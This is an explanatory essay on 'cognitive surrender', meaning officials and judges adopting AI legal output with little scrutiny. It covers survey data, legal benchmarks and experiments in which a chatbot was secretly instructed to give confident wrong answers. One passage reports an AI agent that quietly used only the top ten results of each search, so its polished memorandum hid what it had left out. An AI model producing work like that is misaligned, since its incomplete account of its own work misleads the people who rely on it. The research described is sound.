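# Cognitive surrender and meaningful human control when legal tasks are delegated to AI

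## How legal work is being handed to AI systems

Lawyers, judges and public officials now use artificial intelligence for work that ranges from looking up a statute to writing the decision that ends a case. This practice is harder to assess in law than in most offices because legal systems give many decisions to a particular person, the responsible decision-maker, and expect that person to form a judgment and answer for it. That person may be a judge, a benefits officer or the lawyer who signs a filing. A responsible decision-maker who adopts an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny, which researchers call cognitive surrender, may sign a decision without having made it. How much this matters depends partly on what people delegate, how often they do so, and how good the systems are.

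### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. It answers a legal question by generating text piece by piece. Unless someone has connected it to a database, it does not look anything up, and it can cite a nonexistent case as fluently as a real one. Specialists call such an invention a hallucination.

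An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. Ho and Martin (2026) explain in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that agents can search the web, retrieve documents, write and run code, and revise their plans. One instruction can therefore set off a long chain of steps that the user never sees. Ho and Martin asked an agent to examine how a US environmental body had answered objections when it repealed a set of regulations. In 18 minutes, the agent found a docket of 88,800 public comments, worked through more than 500,000 words of them, and wrote a memorandum with quotations and precise citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had taken just the top ten results of each search, so a judge who had only the memorandum could not have known what was missing.

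Public offices also use an older kind of automation, in which programmers write fixed rules and the software applies them to every case. It does not use a language model, though news reports often call both AI.

Delegation here means handing part of a task to a system while legal responsibility stays with whoever the law assigns it to. In an administrative decision, a public body applies legal rules to someone's case, for example by granting a benefit, refusing a visa or withdrawing a licence. A person who loses can often appeal to a tribunal that reconsiders the merits. Judicial review is narrower. A court examines whether the body acted lawfully (whether it had the power, followed a fair procedure and considered what it had to consider). If it didn't, the court usually sends the matter back for a new decision.

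### Four degrees of delegation

Kinds of delegation differ in how much of the reasoning the person still has to do. A system may find material, draft a text, recommend an outcome, or decide.

Finding material is the most common legal task handed to AI systems. A lawyer might ask for cases on a point of contract law, or an official might have a system pull the relevant records from a claimant's file. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uploads the court filings before a hearing and gets back a timeline of events and claims. In each case the person still has to work out what the material means, but the system's selection has already shaped what they consider.

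Lawyers and officials can have AI systems draft documents for them. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* includes a sample task typical of what lawyers delegate, which is to review a target company's contracts for clauses that a takeover would trigger and write the report for the deal team. An official might ask for a decision letter. Rodriguez told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling in areas of law he knows well, but only after he has decided how to rule. The order matters because a draft written before the decision proposes a conclusion as well as putting it into words.

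A recommendation openly proposes an outcome, as when a lawyer asks a tool whether the client should settle. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, described to Wu asking a tool to analyse the law in the parties' pleadings and getting an answer on whether or not a position is "supported good law". Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA*, which relies largely on a critic's account, describes tools that review records and generate decision recommendations for officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Finding, drafting and recommending are all decision support because a person is still meant to make the decision.

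A decision is automated when the system makes it and it takes effect with no person playing a meaningful part. A lawyer comes close to this by letting an AI agent write and send a document that nobody reads. Automated judging remains hypothetical as a policy, and Wu found no court or vendor proposing to let AI take over the judge's role. Some officials' decisions are already automated. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that automation had processed some veterans' claims from beginning to end. At least 2 percent of the automated decisions contained legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments, and the department checked automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones. The software applied predefined rules. According to Task & Purpose, one such VA tool, for survivors' benefits, extracts data from death certificates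 and application forms, applies its rules and, if the claim succeeds, generates the decision and the letter.

An office's label for its own tool does not settle which degree applies. A VA official told lawmakers that automation only compiles information for staff and "will not deny a claim", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The official and the inspector general may have been describing different tools. But even a tool that only compiles information can affect the result. VA employees interviewed for *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) said that a tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

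### An example: the disability claim

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. An official must decide whether she meets the legal test, which in the United States depends on whether a lasting medical condition prevents her from doing substantial work. Her file contains several hundred pages of clinic notes, scans, employment records and her own statement. An AI system has summarised the file in two pages and drafted a letter refusing the claim, with reasons. The official also has the full file, but other claims are waiting.

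The system has found the relevant material and drafted a decision, and because the draft includes an outcome, it has also made a recommendation. If the summary leaves out a specialist's letter that supports the claim, the draft refusal will still read smoothly. Comparing the draft with the summary won't reveal the omission because both lack the letter, so the official would have to check the file. The official may sign the draft at once, compare it with the summary before signing, or open the file and work out an answer. Formally, the official makes the decision in all three cases.

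The US Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes an existing agency project to flag potential issues in the written reasons for disability decisions and to give the staff who decide claims real-time feedback and decision support. A system that drafts refusals would go further. The agency's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued in August, invited outside advice on using AI, including agents, across its programmes.

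### How far use has gone

The best evidence on judges comes from a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at Northwestern University, randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, keeping each type in proportion. In December 2025, 112 of them responded (22.3%).

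Just over 60% of those judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Asked about purposes, they mostly reported finding things:

| Purpose | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
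| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% is two of the 110 judges who answered that question. So the uses closest to handing over judgment were rare in late 2025, at least as judges reported them.

The figures are rough. LawSites notes that the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to reply. Only six appeals judges replied. Some answers also conflict, since 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" but fifteen of them had said a few questions earlier that they used one of the tools. Some probably do not count using an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as using AI. Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, but several said they did not know whether their staff used AI. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use.

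Lawyers have adopted AI faster than the courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Swoopes, Gu and Glassman interviewed 22 legal professionals for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) and found that 20 used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, so the result cannot be generalized to the whole profession.

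The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI by public agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most do not involve deciding anyone's case. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Whether a use meets that definition is open to argument. Brookings matched entries across two years of inventories and found 32 uses that had lost their earlier high-risk flag. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An official who signs nearly every refusal drafted by an AI system could also say that the system's output is not the principal basis for the decision.

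### How well current models do legal work

AI systems are already good at many legal tasks, so better models alone may not solve the problems of delegating legal work to them. In the blinded study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US contracts professors wrote answers to 40 questions of the sort students ask and then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons. They preferred the AI answer to a fellow professor's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their peers' answers. These were short teaching answers that didn't involve a client or a messy case file.

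Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested a task closer to judging. They gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash sues the driver, and the court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the award depends on which state's law applies. Depending on the version of the case, the judge had to follow either a firm rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard that pointed to the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

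"Correct" here means what the experiment's designers took the doctrine to require. Posner and Saran caution that a judge who departs from doctrine may be using the discretion that a legal standard allows, or pursuing justice in the particular case, and that a perfectly rule-bound machine might endanger the rule of law. The result is strong evidence that a model can apply doctrine to a tidy case file, but it doesn't show whether the model would make a good judge.

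Results on longer assignments are more mixed. Artificial Analysis, an AI benchmarking firm, tests agents on 120 legal tasks written by Harvey, a legal AI company, and a panel of three AI models grades each piece of work against a list of criteria. In late 2026 the leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but passed only 20.8% of the tasks. To pass, a system must meet every criterion and produce no hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A small chance of missing each criterion becomes a large chance of missing at least one. If a task had 27 criteria and the system had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them about 21% of the time.

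A separate run of Harvey's tasks, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026, updated November 19), showed a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and fully passed 27.1% of the tasks. The two sets of scores are not comparable because the test set-ups and grading models differ. Neither has a baseline from human lawyers, who might well miss an item on a long checklist too.

Invented material has become rare in the best systems, though not in all of them. Astra for Law produced about three serious hallucinations per hundred tasks in the Artificial Analysis test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the test's criteria (96.0%) but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task. A reader could easily think the two are equally reliable.

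Nearly everything in the official's draft refusal is likely to be right, which gives the official good reason to trust it and little practice at catching mistakes. But if the benchmark is any guide, the draft is more likely than not to have something required missing or wrong. Even if the refusal had no errors, it would still be unclear whether the official had decided the claim or only signed the refusal.

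## What cognitive surrender means

The term cognitive surrender comes from Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026), who describe it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". A person who surrenders stops working out an answer and adopts the AI's answer as their own.

Shaw and Nave also define surrender as a tendency to defer judgment, effort and responsibility to an AI system, particularly when its output is fluent and confident. Their first definition, which describes a single act rather than a tendency, is more useful in law because a court or tribunal usually wants to know how someone reached a particular decision. An official who rarely defers to software can still surrender on one claim. Under either definition, a person can surrender even when the AI's answer is correct.

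### Intuition, deliberation and artificial cognition

Shaw and Nave build on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. It divides thinking into System 1 (intuition), which is fast and automatic, and System 2 (deliberation), which is slow and effortful. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Most people know two plus two at once but have to work out 1,347 times 12. People tend to move from intuition to deliberation when they notice a conflict, feel unsure or have enough to gain. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that some psychologists think the two-way split is too simple, but it is a convenient shorthand.

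Shaw and Nave add System 3, artificial cognition, to these two, meaning automated reasoning that happens outside the brain, draws on data and responds to the user. An AI answer can look as analytical as one reached by deliberation but take about as little effort as intuition. They suggest that people treat such fluent answers as authoritative, so the doubt that would normally prompt people to think harder is weaker or never arises.

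Their theory describes several ways of getting from a question to an answer. The table applies them to the hypothetical disability claim, in which an AI system has summarised a long file and drafted a refusal.

| Route | Steps | What the official might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Question, System 1, answer | Refuse because the claim resembles other weak ones |
| Deliberation | Question, System 1, doubt, System 2, answer | Notice something odd, read the medical notes and work out whether the claimant meets the legal test |
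| Cognitive offloading | Question, own thinking, AI help, own thinking, answer | Have the AI list every medical appointment by date, then decide what the list proves |
| Cognitive surrender | Question, brief System 1, AI, answer | Glance at the claim, find that the draft sounds right and sign it |
| Autopilot | Question, AI, answer | Sign the draft without taking in what the claim is about |
| Hybrid routes | Various loops | Check the draft before adopting it, overrule it, or adopt it and find reasons afterwards |

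The difference between surrender and autopilot matters little in law, since the official deliberates in neither. The hybrid routes cause more trouble, because an official who adopts the refusal first and then finds good reasons for it leaves a record that looks just like deliberation. Shaw and Nave expected people who surrender to give shorter justifications, but length no longer indicates surrender when the AI writes the justification too.

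Nobody can observe these routes directly. In experiments, Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They counted it as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, and as offloading when someone rejected the wrong answer and got the puzzle right. This proxy is reasonable for puzzles that a moment's checking will solve, but it fits legal work less well, because someone can check an argument carefully and still miss the flaw. It also leaves out everyone who copied a right answer without thinking.

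### Neighbouring ideas

Cognitive offloading means handing a defined piece of work to a tool while still judging the result. Shaw calls it "strategic delegation" in the Capitol Forum interview, and warns that people can slide from it into surrender. Someone who finds that an AI system writes good code may come to trust it and start depending on it for questions where it is less reliable or where their own thinking matters more. An observer could distinguish offloading from surrender by what the person does when the output conflicts with something they know or have in front of them. For example, the AI's list of appointments might omit a hospital stay that the claimant describes in her statement. An official who is offloading has a fair chance of noticing the gap, but one who has surrendered has no reason to check the list against the statement.

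Automation bias, the older idea, concerns mistakes. People act on a machine's wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people favouring a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". Surrender can occur even when the machine is right. An official who signs a correct refusal without reading it has surrendered but made no automation error. Automation bias can also occur without surrender. An official might find the specialist's letter that the AI summary left out, think hard about it, and wrongly conclude that the system must have had good grounds for ignoring it. This official did form a judgment, although a bad one.

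Deferring to a better judge can be perfectly reasonable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes a test from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, on which someone counts as an authority for me if a rational person would judge them likelier than me to reach the right conclusion on the issue. Patients defer to doctors on this basis. The sign of reasoned deference is that it stops when the reasons for it stop. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists four grounds for withholding or revisiting deference to an AI system:

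- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

An observer could vary these conditions and see whether the person's behaviour changes. If someone follows the system just as readily after learning that it mishandles back injuries, they were not deferring to it for good reasons.

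Laziness is harder to separate from surrender because it may be one of the causes, but it does not seem to be the only one. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which concerns students' use of generative AI, sets out a simple account in which people avoid the effort of deliberating whenever a plausible answer is at hand, and repeated use of AI turns this into a habit, which trust speeds up. If laziness were the only cause, people would think for themselves when paid enough, and they would know when they hadn't. Shaw and Nave found that money combined with feedback reduced surrender without ending it, and that access to AI made people more confident even though about half its answers were wrong.

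An experiment with a different design gives more reason to doubt that laziness is the whole explanation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about obscure visual details in films, chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. Declining was presumably at least as easy as copying the AI's answer, yet people with access to AI hardly ever declined. Even when a wrong answer cost them money, they declined far less often than people without AI. The stakes were only ten cents a question, though, so the experiment can't show what people would do with a career or a client at risk.

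### A clerk's draft and a checked citation

Judges signed other people's drafts long before AI. Suppose a judge receives a draft ruling from a law clerk, skims it and signs. The judge has failed to form a judgment, just as in cognitive surrender, but Shaw and Nave's definition doesn't cover this case because the answer came from a person. The main difference is that the clerk presumably did form a judgment and can explain it when the judge asks. If the clerk got the ruling from a chatbot and passed it on unexamined, neither of them has formed a judgment, and the judge has adopted an AI system's answer without knowing it. This is a realistic possibility, because several federal judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know whether their staff used AI.

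Rodriguez told Wu that he decides first. A judge who does this and then has a clerk or a chatbot write the ruling is offloading the drafting, provided the judge reads the draft closely enough to check that it matches the decision.

A lawyer might have an AI system write a brief, then look up every citation and find that every case exists and every quotation is accurate, but never consider whether the cases support the conclusion or how the other side will respond. It would be odd to describe this as little or no scrutiny, since the checking may have taken all afternoon. But the lawyer scrutinised only the citations and surrendered on the argument. A person can therefore surrender on one question about a document and not on another, so anyone alleging surrender needs to say which question the person failed to consider.

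EDRM's *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes legal judgment as stepping back from the most plausible answer, imagining the problem from other perspectives and testing whether the first conclusion still holds, and it says that verification cannot replace this. Many lawyers working without AI would fail to meet this demanding standard when they are busy. A more modest test would be to ask the lawyer for the weakest step in the brief, since someone who has thought about the argument will usually have an answer.

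### Agreement after reading the file

An official who reads the whole disability file, works out an answer and agrees with the AI's draft refusal has not surrendered. From outside, this looks the same as signing the draft unread, because the official agrees with the AI in both cases.

High agreement should also be expected when the official and the AI are both accurate. Suppose an official decides yes-or-no claims without seeing the AI's drafts, each gets 95% of the claims right, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25% of claims) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%), for a total of 90.5%, even though the AI has no influence on the official. If they tend to make mistakes on the same difficult claims, they will agree more often.

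In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues had people classify diseases before and after seeing AI advice. They point out that when a person's first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that start from the person's first answer. The switch fraction is how often people abandon that answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move from their answer towards the AI's. If a judge first values an injury at $100,000, sees an AI figure of $200,000 and settles on $150,000, the weight of advice is one half.

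Changing one's mind isn't surrender in itself, since the AI may have offered a good reason. It matters more whether the person changes it for correct recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. To measure this, an observer has to calculate the follow rate and the override rate (the shares of recommendations that a person accepts and rejects) separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

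How often an official follows an AI system's recommendations overall can be a poor measure of how well they catch its mistakes. For example, two officials might use a system that is right 95% of the time. The first follows 95% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, while the second follows 95% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. Few managers would notice the difference between their overall rates, 95% and about 92%, but the first official catches 5% of the system's mistakes and the second catches 70%.

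Good outcomes do not rule out cognitive surrender. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants saw its advice in four formats. The format changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. In the best format, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66.9% of trials, while someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

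Even the first official's record doesn't prove that the official never formed a judgment. A person might read every file closely but lack the skill to spot the system's mistakes. The record would then show that the review adds little, which is a serious problem for the office. Establishing whether the official formed a judgment would require evidence of the process, such as whether the official recorded a view before seeing the draft or can explain the decision from the file.

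### Deferring to a better record

The hardest case for the definition is an official who has thought about the matter and follows the AI because it has a better record. Philosophers call this reason the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than I am, I will be right most often by adopting its answers outright, and mixing in my own opinion will only lower my accuracy.

In yes-or-no decisions, overruling the system improves the results only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the official overrules. If an official who is right 80% of the time overrules a system that is right 95% of the time whenever they disagree, the official will often fail that test. But an official who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve the results by overruling it mainly in cases where it is wrong.

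Lange argues that users should treat the AI's answer as one weighty reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons, and should defer to it unless one of the four grounds for withholding deference applies. The system may have missed something the user knows, and users may assume it has already taken everything into account because its general record is so good. It also gives few of the signs of trouble that people give, such as hesitation.

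In the disability claim, the official can follow Lange's rule only by reading the file. The specialist's letter is the kind of evidence the system may have failed to consider, and it appears only there. An official who relies on the system's record and signs without reading the file will never come across a reason to disagree with the system.

But the official may have good evidence that the system handles such files better than people do, even counting its omissions. In that case, the official has formed a sound judgment about the system but none about the claimant. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in some fields, such as risk assessment. Nave told the Capitol Forum that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it", and would not want policy to interfere with people who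 knowingly surrender and take responsibility for doing so.

This concession matters for law because it separates two objections to surrender. The first is that surrender produces wrong decisions, an objection that depends on the system and weakens as systems improve. The second is that the person legally required to decide did not do so, which a better system doesn't fix. Surrender to a reliable tool may be harmless when a legal task requires only a correct result, such as adding up the weeks someone worked. But if the law requires a particular person's judgment, a correct result doesn't make up for the lack of it. Whether the law should require that judgment is a separate question.

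Nave's exception for people who take responsibility also fits private decisions better than official ones. Someone who lets a chatbot plan their holiday has to live with a bad plan, but when an official lets one refuse a benefit, the claimant bears the consequences, and the official cannot accept that risk on the claimant's behalf. Shaw and Nave add that people may not know when or why they have deferred, and an official who doesn't know this can hardly take responsibility for the choice.

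Better systems may make the second complaint more pressing. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* observes that a judge has reason to be sceptical of obviously defective output but may have none when the output is excellent. On that view, AI could influence judging most when it works well, and judging is more than producing answers the law permits.

### Whether automation bias already covers the ground

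Cognitive surrender may not be a new idea, because some writers use "automation bias", which psychologists have studied for decades, broadly enough to include it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, which is about military AI, applies the term to overreliance and the "inappropriate offloading of judgment to machines". Shaw and Nave argue, however, that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating.

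Their own experiments make that reply less convincing. They count surrender when someone follows a wrong answer, which is also what automation-bias researchers count. The two measures overlap heavily, and a new name is no reason to set aside the older research.

The better reason for keeping the new term is that it covers correct decisions that no person actually made. Automation bias usually refers to errors, so it doesn't cover an official who signs a hundred sound refusals without reading them. A claimant who was entitled to an official's judgment might still object. The distinction may matter little in a cockpit, where the aim is to land the aircraft, but it matters in an office where the law also governs who decides.

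### Influence before the question

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Before You Think*. They regard Shaw and Nave's evidence for surrender as rigorous but think Shaw and Nave look for AI's influence in the wrong place. Their Tri-System Theory mostly describes a person who has a question, consults a chatbot and gets an answer. Increasingly, though, AI chooses, ranks and frames information before the person has a question, as with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call this layer System 0 because it works before intuition and deliberation begin.

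They also argue that such a system can become part of a person's mind, much as a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Unlike a notebook, the system has goals that a company chose. They use the term "cognitive colonization" for cases where those goals shape a person's thinking from within, unnoticed, and in ways the person would reject on reflection. On this view, the person does not surrender to an outside authority, because the system is part of their own mind.

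They also object that surrender is just epistemic deference, the familiar habit of taking someone else's word, and that people would probably behave the same way towards a confident human adviser. Shaw and Nave told the Capitol Forum that AI differs because it is always available, covers almost every subject and takes hardly any effort to consult. Those are differences of degree, as their critics would point out. But the concept doesn't have to be new to be useful in law. If a judge who signs a clerk's ruling unread has the same failing as one who surrenders to AI, that is a reason to worry about both.

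The other complaint is that the term "System 3" conflicts with the idea of surrender, since people surrender to something outside them, not to a part of their own mind. This is a fair criticism of the label, but Shaw and Nave do place System 3 outside the brain, and the definition of surrender works just as well if it refers only to a person and a machine.

The claim about timing is the most important of the three, and the evidence addresses only part of it. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice had much the same effect when it appeared on the screen unasked, so surrender doesn't depend on someone choosing to consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave's theory also allows for slower influence, because in one of its hybrid routes repeated exposure to AI reshapes a person's intuitions. But the participants in those experiments already had a question in front of them, so the experiments don't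 test the case in which AI has determined which questions a person thinks to ask.

System 0 has less direct evidence behind it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) finds the idea useful but calls it a theoretical proposal that still lacks direct empirical validation. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues acknowledge that not all AI currently works this way, and that colonization is a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet cleanly isolated.

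A legal example can illustrate their point without a theory of the extended mind. Suppose the official distrusts the draft refusal, sets it aside and spends an hour reasoning from the two-page summary. The official has deliberated and reached an independent view of everything in the summary, and so has not surrendered the question of whether those facts meet the legal test. But the specialist's letter is still missing from the summary, and the official has accepted, probably without noticing, the AI's answer to the earlier question of what the file contained.

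## Experiments on how people treat wrong AI answers

Experiments can help answer whether an official would notice that a draft refusal is wrong. Shaw and Nave tested a simpler version of this question in three studies and a small online repeat of the first, which together covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

### The puzzles and the planted errors

Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes a little thought. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

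Some participants worked alone. Others had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could question it freely or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It added a short explanation in both cases. Because chance decided which puzzles got a wrong answer, a difference in accuracy between the two groups of puzzles must come from the chatbot's responses.

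Shaw and Nave recorded whether people opened the chat, whether they gave its answer, whether they got the puzzle right, and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They also measured trust in AI, reasoning ability, and "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

### Accuracy with a right and a wrong chatbot

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. Those 121 solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These two figures include the puzzles, nearly half, on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

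Average confidence was 11.7 points higher with the chatbot (77.0) than without it (65.3). People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of on their own, so someone who would have said 10 cents anyway counts as having followed it. Shaw and Nave did not collect people's first answers, which would have shown who changed their mind. When first answers are missing, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who had AI with a group that did not.

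A similar comparison gives a rough correction for Study 1. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. If those people were typical, they would have solved about 46% alone, so the wrong answers made them miss roughly six in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. They may not have been typical, since people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often. The effect is still large, but smaller than "four out of five" suggests.

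Access to the chatbot helped participants on average, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) concluded that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." Participants with access solved about 51% of the puzzles even though the chatbot was wrong half the time, because its right answers raised scores more than its wrong answers lowered them. If people had kept trusting it to the same degree, access would have made them worse off only once it was wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles.

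An average like this is less reassuring in law, because the gains and losses fall on different people. If officials behaved like these participants, a claimant whose file the system misread would be worse off than if the official had worked without the system. Better decisions for other claimants would not be a reason to reject her appeal.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with the chatbot.

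Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but people under the limit opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). They were, however, worse at correcting it. Across all three studies, when people consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Under the time limit, successful corrections fell to 6.2% and failed ones rose to 13.8%. Hurried officials may therefore trust AI no more than unhurried ones do, but be less able to correct an answer they doubt.

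Study 3 tested whether motivation would help people reject wrong AI answers. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the AI's right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

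| Puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, but most when people had no chatbot. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the unpaid group and 18.7 in the paid group. The figures without AI rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference between these two drops could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. Overall, the paid group did about as well with the chatbot (63.3%) as without it.

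Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their results can't show whether payment, feedback or both helped. In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers, while people with higher need for cognition or reasoning ability were more likely to correct them.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Participants in those studies could only solve a puzzle or get it wrong, but in the film experiments that Marcoccia and colleagues reported in July 2026, people could also decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people got the same six questions, such as which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, did badly on these questions because such details rarely appear in written text.

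In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 29.6 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and people with it averaged 75.9.

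In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was above one half. Participants with AI still declined 2% to 8% of the questions, against 21% to 41% without it. When the advice appeared automatically, people with money at stake got 14% right and declined 7%, which implies an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than a cent for people without AI.

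Stakes did change some behaviour. In the third experiment in this series to offer optional advice with confidence ratings left out, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions and got 16% right, compared with 5.27 questions and 11% for people with no money at stake. Where stakes made people decline to answer more often, the increase was small and similar with or without AI. The data therefore did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that access to AI would weaken this effect.

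Trusting the AI could have been a good general policy that failed because the researchers picked questions on which it would fail. Participants did not know that the advice was wrong, and a chatbot is a reasonable place to look for facts about films. Stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. The team therefore goes too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the result cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether declining to answer drops as much when the AI is usually right.

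It is more worrying that people gave up right answers, because they normally give other people's advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

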